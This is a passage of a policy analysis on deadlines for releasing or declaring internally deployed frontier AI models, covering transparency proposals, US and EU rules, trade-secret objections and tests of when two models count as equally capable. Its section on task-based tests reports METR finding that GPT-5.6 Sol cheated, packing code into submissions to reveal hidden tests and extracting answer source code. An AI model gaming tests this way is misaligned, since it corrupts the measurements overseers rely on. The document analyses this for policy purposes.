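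This would remove the advantage a company gets from secret methods. A company would gain little by inventing a more powerful but less controllable kind of model if its competitors could copy the idea at once. The plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% under a system designed to keep algorithms secure. Its argument for accepting this is that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects, and that public scrutiny would improve the rules. The plan also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety tests that would embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results.

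A METR employee writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence explains why open research appeals to outside evaluators. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had provided. These restrictions made it hard to discover problems that nobody had thought to ask about. If the research were open, outsiders could look for such problems themselves.

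The same writer calls the plan "a very tall order" because it would wipe out much of the companies' intellectual property and give away a large part of the US lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Total transparency is therefore mainly useful to someone drafting a time limit now as the extreme case, in which nearly everything is open from the start.

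### The case for a period of grace

A duty to release or share a model as soon as staff can use it would be difficult to obey, because a company needs time to test the model, build safeguards and set up enough computing to serve it to outsiders. If Anthropic had been required to give the public access to Mythos Preview on the day its staff got it, it would have had to finish safeguards for every customer before its own engineers could start using the model.

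The government might also cause the delay. The 30-day review under the June 2026 executive order could use up much of a short deadline, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify. A rule-maker therefore can't tell in advance which models will need the extra time. Officials can also intervene case by case, as they did with GPT-5.6 and, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), with a similar directive on Fable 5. Under a strict release duty, a company in that position would have to choose between following the law and following the government's request.

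A grace period lets insiders keep their advantage while it lasts, so the AI Futures essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It applies the same reasoning to government delays, though the restrictions on Fable 5 may have delayed some internal use as well.

A rule could give developers time to prepare for release without the full advantage of keeping a model internal. For example, it could let a developer delay release for N days after first internal deployment but forbid it from using the model for AI research during that time. If the government asked for a longer delay, the ban would last longer too. Difficult cases would remain, because building a model's safeguards is itself a kind of AI research, and the rule would have to allow it.

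The grace period could also depend on the recipient. Evaluators could get access at once, because there are few of them and they need a version with few safeguards. Rival developers and the public could get access later. *Position* already accepts a delay for the public, since it proposes releasing small "analog" models after a specified lag. Access parity also allows some delay, since it counts a gap as small if insiders get less than 1.2 times the research speedup that outsiders get. The delay can therefore be longer when progress is slow and must be shorter when it is fast.

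The table compares the proposals as their authors describe them, without an added grace period.

| Proposal | Who gets access | When | Price | Safeguards | Insider advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release first | Anyone | Before the developer uses the model for AI research | None stated | Possibly blocks on frontier AI research | Exclusive use of the model to build its successor |
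| Kokotajlo's commitment | At least 10,000 outside researchers | Whenever the company is using the model | None stated | Heavy monitoring | Being the only ones able to examine the model |
| Access parity | Safety researchers, auditors and similar groups | With at most a small gap | No markup | Few enough not to obstruct the work | Much better AI help than outside safety groups have |
| Forethought's sharing by capability | Varies from a few official bodies to the public | No date stated; defenders first for hacking | None stated | Monitoring by several parties | Exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup |
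| Internal model transparency | Researchers at rival developers, possibly evaluators | From first internal deployment | Unsettled | None stated | A research lead over rivals |
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Immediately | Buyers pay for computing | Secure weights and limits on outgoing data | Secret research methods |

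## Proposals and laws that make developers declare a capability by a deadline

A developer can meet a declaration requirement without giving anyone access to its model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the declaration proposal that comes closest to a time limit. A company would have to disclose information about a model clearly more capable than its public ones once it had deployed the model internally for longer than a set period. It could include the information in its next quarterly report. Greenblatt does not specify the period, and he suggests that the requirement could apply only above some absolute level of capability, to keep costs down.

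The delays from the waiting period and the reporting schedule add up. For example, if the waiting period were 60 days and reports were due every 90, outsiders would learn of a model 60 to 150 days after its first internal deployment, depending on when in the quarter the waiting period ended. Greenblatt would also let companies delay the disclosure, and thinks a few months is probably acceptable unless progress has sped up massively. An extra 60-day delay would change the range to 120 to 210 days.

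On these figures, Mythos Preview would not have triggered the duty, because Anthropic announced it 42 days after giving it to staff. If there were no waiting period and reports were due at the end of each calendar quarter, Anthropic would have had to declare the model by 31 March 2026, a week before it did. Under the same rule, a model that staff first used on 1 April could have stayed secret until the end of June.

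### Why quarterly reports

Greenblatt sees large drawbacks in tying new disclosures to model releases, though doing so would be convenient because companies already test a model and publish a system card at that point. Companies are often in a great hurry to release, so staff would be under pressure to finish any disclosure that blocks a release on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers would waste effort on rushed paperwork. A report due on a fixed date doesn't delay a launch, so staff can take more care with it.

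Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have usually been using it for a while, and a thief could already have stolen it. A duty that applies only at release may lead companies and regulators to treat unreleased models as safe. It also misses models that a company never releases, which matter most when they are far ahead of the public ones. His example is an internal model more than a year ahead at the 2025 rate of progress. Such a duty may also give a company another reason to keep a model to itself.

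A duty that began at first internal deployment would cover such models sooner. Greenblatt opposes this for now, arguing that it would make the rush worse and become harder to apply as training and internal deployment grow more complicated, and that companies would resist describing models they haven't released.

Under Greenblatt's schedule, a model can do harm before anyone reports on it, and regulators would in effect be using the last report as evidence about the next model. He accepts this as long as progress is fairly slow and continuous and companies' safeguards would also suffice for the models they might train in the next six months or so. But Charnock and colleagues call Mythos Preview's improvement in hacking a significant leap, so a report on its predecessor might have given little warning. Greenblatt would want more frequent reports if AI began to speed up AI research.

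### Telling only the government

The America First Policy Institute wants companies to inform the government sooner, for national security reasons. The June export controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the institute, a reportedly leaked copy of the Commerce Department's letter named only those two models, so foreign employees who lost access to Mythos 5 could still have used a better model that the government didn't know about. The institute also fears that a foreign state could steal an undisclosed model, which might give it better hacking tools than the agencies defending against it have.

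The institute's mildest option is to reinterpret Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review. Under the order, developers and officials jointly determine whether "model(s) under development" qualify for review. The institute suggests that agencies read this phrase as giving them access to an unreleased model as soon as it equals or beats the best one otherwise available inside the company. Under a stronger option, the President would require companies to give this access to agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury. Under the remaining option, companies would report on their best undisclosed models periodically, perhaps monthly, instead of giving access to them. The reports would cover benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to running the models, and known vulnerabilities, and could be voluntary or compulsory.

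Requiring immediate access removes the delay in Greenblatt's scheme, but the duty applies at every stage of development. A model improves throughout training, so a single training run could trigger the duty many times.

The institute doesn't name a legal power that would let the President compel any of this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a precedent by using the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training of very large models, whether or not they planned to release them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

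For someone worried about concentrated power, the recipients are a bigger problem than the legal basis, because the NSA, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are all part of the executive branch. Forethought wants more than one branch to have access.

### What a report would contain

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a developer should disclose. Their proposal covers models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. It still covers these models when customers can also use them, which suits the aim of overseeing risky internal work. A rule aimed only at secrecy could end the duty to disclose once a model is released.

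| Category | Examples of what the developer would report | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores for AI research and coding; how internal models differ from public ones; their share of the computing used to run models internally | Reveals strategy and may make rivals speed up |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
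| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Shows attackers, or a misaligned model, where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many staff have access and how senior they are; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrasses the company and may discourage it from looking for problems |

If companies find the full list too much, the paper would prioritise four items: a broad description of how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models; the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses; its safety mitigations; and the proportion of changes to its training process that human experts review.

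Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has run, but gave these questions lower priority. That makes sense for judging whether internal use is safe, but a regulator enforcing a time limit would need each deployment's start date more than almost anything else on the list. Adding it should take companies little effort, since Charnock and colleagues expect them to draw up an inventory of their internal models anyway.

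A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and would report new benchmark scores at each major internal update. Both kinds of report would be due at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues leave the definition of a significant change to future work, but discuss one based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Under that definition, a developer would file an update when something invalidated its previous safety case, or when the developer gave a model a new kind of privileged task. A 90-day report could be short if little had changed.

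They concede that frequent changes could push developers to rush reports or file them badly. Greenblatt makes the same complaint about duties tied to release. The 90-day maximum is their main safeguard against a company that never admits to a significant change. The benchmarks may also become less informative as the best models approach the maximum score.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest model. Their proposed format would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU, so companies would not have to describe the same model separately for each.

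### What existing rules require

Existing rules differ most in what starts the clock. The FRONTIER Act, in the last row, is a bill before Congress.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Unreleased models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | California Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the assessment | Yes |
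| RAISE Act, New York (from 1 January 2027) | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Quarterly | State regulator | Confidential summary of the assessment | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or provider learns that it will | Without delay, and within two weeks | European Commission | Notice, with evidence that the threshold is met | Probably in some cases |
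| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market; serious incidents | Detailed report by market placement; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Risk framework, model report, incident reports | By the framework and incident reports, but generally not the model report |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days before that release | US government agencies | Use of the model | Unclear for models under development; no if no release is planned |
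| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use; a new frontier model | Commerce to set up a reporting channel within 180 days of enactment | Commerce Department; the public for model reports | Risk reports and model reports | Yes for risk reports |

California's SB 53 comes closest to Greenblatt's quarterly schedule. It requires developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, a duty that *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes in full. The summary need not identify each new model, so an official could learn that a company considers its internal use safe without learning that it has a much better model than it had last quarter. The developer may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. A time limit is weak if the company can reschedule it, though "reasonable" presumably rules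 out very long intervals.

The quarterly duty applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test reasonably spares small firms, but it also exempts any company that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, could in principle build an extremely capable one and remain below the revenue threshold because it has no customers.

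New York's RAISE Act is similar and sets the same quarterly interval for internal-use summaries. It also requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, so officials will know which companies to ask about internal models, even if they don't know which models exist.

Both states set much shorter deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These laws show that legislatures are willing to set short deadlines that start when a company discovers something in its own systems. However, the deadlines don't cover a new capability that works as intended, because that is not an incident.

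Article 52 of the EU AI Act resembles a duty to declare a capability by a fixed deadline. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Companies plan computing power in advance, so a provider can know before training ends that a model will exceed this threshold. The notice can therefore come very early, but it conveys little about what the model can do, since every recent frontier model is probably above the threshold.

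It is less clear whether Article 52 covers a model that its developer only uses internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, points to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act under which a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts the system into service. Kwon and Casper reason that most internal deployments would qualify, because staff normally use a model through such a system. The recital also exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This last point supports Kwon and Casper's reading, although recitals are not binding in themselves.

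Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which elaborates the Act's duties, commit to reporting much more detail. A signatory's model report contains evaluation results and descriptions of capabilities, but it is not due until the model goes on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government the model itself, but it counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so there is no deadline if a company plans no release. The Federation of American Scientists says that the NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified benchmarks that the NSA helps to set. A developer can't check whether officials apply the same standard to its rivals. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy commentator Dave Kasten calls the 30-day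 review a reasonable compromise, but considers visibility into internal deployments the bigger question. He notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it.

### Where a model can slip through

Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as they stood in January 2026. They found that internal models could go without oversight because the rules' scope is unclear, assessments go out of date, and regulators lack information.

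The California and New York laws both require developers to review risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively", so their scope is unclear. The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how heavily the company relies on the results. The federal bill would prohibit companies from deploying a model without complying with its evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so the ban would not cover a model kept internal.

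Assessments go out of date because companies keep changing the models they use. In one example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may have substantially different capabilities, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. Quarterly reports limit how long an assessment can stay out of date, but SB 53 and RAISE require only summaries, without the underlying test data. The EU Code requires an update when a change materially undermines the previous safety argument, but the provider decides whether it does.

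The information problem is most obvious in the federal bill, which would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials would first have to know there was something to ask for. Unless a whistleblower came forward, a company could run a highly capable model for years without giving officials a reason to ask.

Kwon and Casper suggest that a duty could begin once a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These tests fit the purpose well but depend on the company's own account of how it uses the model. As an alternative, they suggest starting the duty once the company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. This limit would act like a deadline that arrives sooner with heavier use. All else equal, a company running 1,000 copies of a model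 would reach it 100 times as fast as one running ten. The limit would be harder to game than a definition of extensive use, though a company doing a small amount of very dangerous work might stay below it.

### The federal bill

Congress may replace some of the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish their risk assessments before releasing a new model, the arrangement Greenblatt warns against. Roll Call reported that companies' safety frameworks would also have to cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

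The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own development, storage and use of a model. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that all frontier developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model. The duty to report risk is more useful for unreleased models, but a company could have an enormous lead in AI research without concluding that its model poses a catastrophic risk.

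The bill's future is uncertain. As of September, none of the package had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Politico then reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to develop further AI largely without people. Supporters of a time limit worry most about this use of internal models, and her version would bring federal law closer to covering it.

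Saxena reported that the package would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and that Trahan's office expected it to federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's reported new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Under that version, a state could perhaps keep a 30-day declaration duty.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

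A US developer could argue that compulsory disclosure takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing this data could be a taking if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

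That exchange is harder to find when a company keeps a model internal, since it isn't asking for permission to sell anything. The company could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A duty to publish training methods would invite a similar challenge. A duty to report capabilities seems safer, because a rival can't learn from a high benchmark score how to achieve it. Such a report could still reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as the existence of a new model well before its launch.

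The main reply is that the government can keep the information confidential. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have good reason to fear leaks, security breaches and public-records laws, but note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle commercial secrets. Doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a high-level summary and giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Some facts could go to regulators first and become public after a short delay.

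A separate objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient when a law requires factual commercial information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court considered this compelled speech on controversial questions, with no commercial transaction involved.

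Neither case concerned AI capabilities, so it is uncertain how they apply to a duty to declare them. The lenient rule for advertising fits internal models poorly, because nobody is advertising or selling them. A regulator can reply that a confidential report of test results resembles the filings other regulated companies routinely make, and does not force the company to say anything publicly. This argument is stronger for benchmark scores, start dates and computing power than for a company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. A drafter worried about a legal challenge would therefore do better to ask for measurements, which are also more useful for enforcing a deadline.

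### What insiders keep

A declaration doesn't end insiders' exclusive use of the model. If a company deploys a model internally for 180 days and reports it on day 90, outsiders know about it for the last 90 days but still can't use it. The company's staff can spend all 180 days using it to build a successor.

Knowing about a capability can also be of little practical help. If Anthropic had only declared what Mythos Preview could do, the makers of operating systems and browsers would have learned that their products had undiscovered flaws, but not which ones to fix. Anthropic's restricted release helped them more because they could use the model to look for the flaws.

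Some recipients of a declaration could act on it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order restricting a developer's internal use of a model. But this power is for imminent catastrophic risks, and a company that quietly uses its model to pull ahead of its competitors might never pose one. Telling those competitors about the capability could help them respond, though Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing figures on internal computing would also make them race harder.

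The America First Policy Institute's two access options would go further by letting the government use the model. The company would no longer have exclusive access, but only executive agencies would be added, so the decisions would stay with the small group of company leaders and officials that Kokotajlo worries about.

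## Deciding what counts as the same capability

A deadline has to apply to something that a regulator can recognise. If it applied to a model, identified by its name or version number, a company could obey the rule for years without releasing anything, because developers replace their models so often.

### Why a rule about a named model fails

Suppose a law requires a developer to release each internal model within 90 days of its first internal deployment, but the duty lapses if the developer stops using the model. Suppose the developer replaces its internal model every 49 days, the median gap between frontier releases that R&D World reported for early 2026. Both numbers are illustrative. Staff start using model A on day 0 and switch to model B on day 49, when A has 41 days left. They switch to model C on day 98, when B also has 41 days left. If this continues, no model reaches its deadline,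 so the developer never has to release one.

A rule based on capability levels gives a different result for the same dates. Suppose level 1 means solving half of a fixed set of research tasks, and level 2 means solving three quarters of them. A reaches level 1, B is slightly better but stays below level 2, and C reaches level 2. The time limit for each level starts on the day any internal system first reaches it.

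| Day | Inside the company | Rule about a named model | Rule about a capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using A, which reaches level 1 | A's 90 days begin | Level 1's 90 days begin |
| 49 | B replaces A | A's duty lapses and B's 90 days begin | Level 1 has 41 days left |
| 90 | Staff are using B | Nothing is due | The company must offer a model at level 1 |
| 98 | C replaces B and reaches level 2 | B's duty lapses and C's 90 days begin | Level 2's 90 days begin |
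| 147 | D replaces C | C's duty lapses and D's 90 days begin | Level 2 has 41 days left |
| 188 | Staff are using D | Nothing is due | The company must offer a model at level 2 |

The company can choose which model to offer. On day 90 it might release B, or a cheaper, equally capable model that it built for customers.

A drafter could instead keep the rule about named models and drop the exception for retired ones. The company would have to release A on day 90 and B on day 139, so the public would always be 90 days behind. That works if each model is a separate product. But a company that fine-tunes its internal model every day would have to release a new version every day from day 90 on. The law would then have to state which changes are too small to count, so the drafter would still have to decide when two models are the same.

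Such a rule would also force companies to release their experiments. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily use an internal model it calls Model 2, which appears more powerful than Mythos 5. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Under a capability rule, Anthropic could keep Model 2 internal as long as it released something equally capable within the time limit.

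When the time limit applies to each model, a company benefits from calling every version new, because that restarts the clock. Applying the limit to capabilities instead gives the company a reason to claim that its internal model is no better than one it has already released, because then it doesn't have to release or disclose anything. A regulator therefore needs a test of sameness that can show when this claim is false.

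### Shared lineage

Under the simplest test, two systems count as the same if they come from the same base model or training run. A regulator can apply it without evaluating either system, since developers know how they made each model. Charnock and colleagues have proposed that companies report whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, or is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of it. The test also works well when models are fine-tuned daily, because a company can't restart the time limit by making a small change.

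The evaluator METR made a partly similar judgement about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the model a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, with no changes to architecture or training incentives that mattered for the risks in question. But it also measured what the model could do, rather than relying only on the model's relationship to GPT-5.

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 show why shared ancestry isn't enough to treat two models as the same capability. Anthropic says that, like the previous pair, they have identical weights but different safeguards, and that Fable 5.1 is on general release while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted users. Under a lineage test, releasing Fable 5.1 would fully satisfy a duty to release Mythos 5.1.

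Yet outsiders don't get quite the same capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so chance could explain part of the difference. The average also understates the loss for anyone working in a field that the safeguards block. For example, when Fable 5 users made cybersecurity requests, Opus 4.8 handled them.

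A company can also make a large improvement look minor by keeping the same model family name. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", so people asked where those evaluations were.

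Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results. The post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* concludes that the updated Deep Think was a way of running 3.1 Pro. If so, customers were using 3.1 Pro for a week before Google announced it.

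The public had access to Deep Think, so Google wasn't keeping the capability internal. But a company facing a time limit could make the same argument about a model that only its staff can use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls 3.1 Pro the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, so a test based on model families would treat it as the same as Gemini 3 Pro. 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on its own. If Deep Think was running on it, 46 of the 53.5 points gained came from the new model and the other 7.5 came from the way Deep Think runs it.

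A stricter lineage test could require both models to come from the same training run. It would catch a case like Deep Think if 3.1 Pro came from a new run, but every new run would also start a new time limit, even if the resulting model were no better. A company could still distill a small, weak model from its best one and release that instead, pointing out that the two share an ancestor.

### Equal benchmark scores

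A regulator can compare benchmark scores for any two models, however their developers made them. Two models count as equally capable if their scores differ by less than a set margin. The regulator has to measure that margin from a fixed level or from the best public model, not from the previous internal one. Suppose the margin is three points and each new internal model scores two points higher than the last. Each model counts as equal to the one it replaced, but after five replacements the company's model scores ten points higher than the first.

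The margin must also allow for measurement error, which can exceed the difference between generations. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index.

| Model | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The intervals overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to prove from this index that the newest model was better. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, while Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. A company could truthfully say that its overall score had hardly changed even though its score in one field had doubled. It therefore makes sense to set a separate level for each capability.

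An index is also awkward to write into law because Anthropic recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which slightly shifts the scores of older models. A law that set the level at 161 would have to specify which edition of the index to use.

The harness can make a much bigger difference than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

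Reasoning effort mattered less than the harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI changed the harness settings but not the model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

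The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its coverage.

If a law set the level at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would reach it with only one of the two harnesses. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, since they all work under the same conditions. For a time limit, what people can do with the best setup available to them matters more. A regulator should therefore test the internal model with the best harness that staff have, and the public model with the best one that outsiders have. If a company kept a harness like the Provider Adapter to itself, it could release the model and still keep much of its advantage.

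The America First Policy Institute's test covers any system, at any stage of development, that equals or beats the company's own best on the government's classified benchmark. Because the test doesn't set a fixed level, nobody has to update it as models improve. It also achieves the institute's aim of stopping companies from escaping a rule by slightly altering a model or by saying they don't intend to release that version.

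The test works less well for a time limit. A company far behind its rivals would trigger it whenever it matched its own best model, though the institute partly deals with this by limiting its compulsory option to models that the government considers advanced enough. The benchmark also measures only hacking at first, and the institute would add other fields, such as biological weapons, later. A model that was far better at AI research than anything else in the company could avoid the time limit because it was slightly worse at hacking. When a new model only equals the company's previous best, the old deadline should still apply. Otherwise, the company could get another 90 days for a model that is no better.

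### Equal performance on real tasks

Tests that resemble a professional's work are closer to what a company gains from a model, but they require more judgement about what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its own harness. On one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

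| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February. A company in OpenAI's position could choose that figure and argue that it had nothing new to release. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That judgment is reasonable but hard to turn into a legal test.

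Whoever writes a rule that uses tasks like these has to decide how to count cheating, and the answer may depend on the capability. It seems right to count cheating as failure in software engineering, because an employer wants working software, but in hacking it is evidence of skill, since breaking into a test's hidden files is a form of hacking.

Companies can also test models on problems from their own work. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

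Newer models don't always score higher. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from what appears to be CoBench: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for Model 2. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short. If the government used CoBench for the America First Policy Institute's test, Mythos 5.1 would fall just below the company's best score and would not be covered.

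CoBench probably measures the research advantage better than any public benchmark does, but an outsider can't run it without seeing the company's confidential material. A regulator also couldn't use it to compare two companies, because each would use its own problems and grader. Some older tests have also become too easy. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

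"AI research" may also be too broad to count as one capability. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and shared its findings with Anthropic. The model was much better than Opus 5 and Fable 5 in a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR also thought that Anthropic might have trained its models on tasks similar to the speedrun. If a rule listed only "AI research", the company could argue that the below-expert results mattered more than the speedrun result.

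### Equal usefulness to insiders and outsiders

A time limit is meant to keep insiders from being able to do much more than everyone else, so the most direct test compares how much work each group can do with the best model available to it. The proposal for access parity does this by limiting insiders' research speedup to 1.2 times that of outsiders. This test accounts for refusals, prices, usage limits and private harnesses without a separate clause for each.

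This is hard to measure. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that staff had an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. If outsiders got a threefold gain from the best public model, the ratio would be 4/3, or about 1.33, and the company would fail the test. But Anthropic has also said that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. A company's research can speed up much less than individual tasks do, because some steps still take as long as before. If research inside the company ran 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and research outside ran 1.35 times as fast, the ratio would be only 1.11, so the same company could pass if the rule measured research speed instead of staff productivity.

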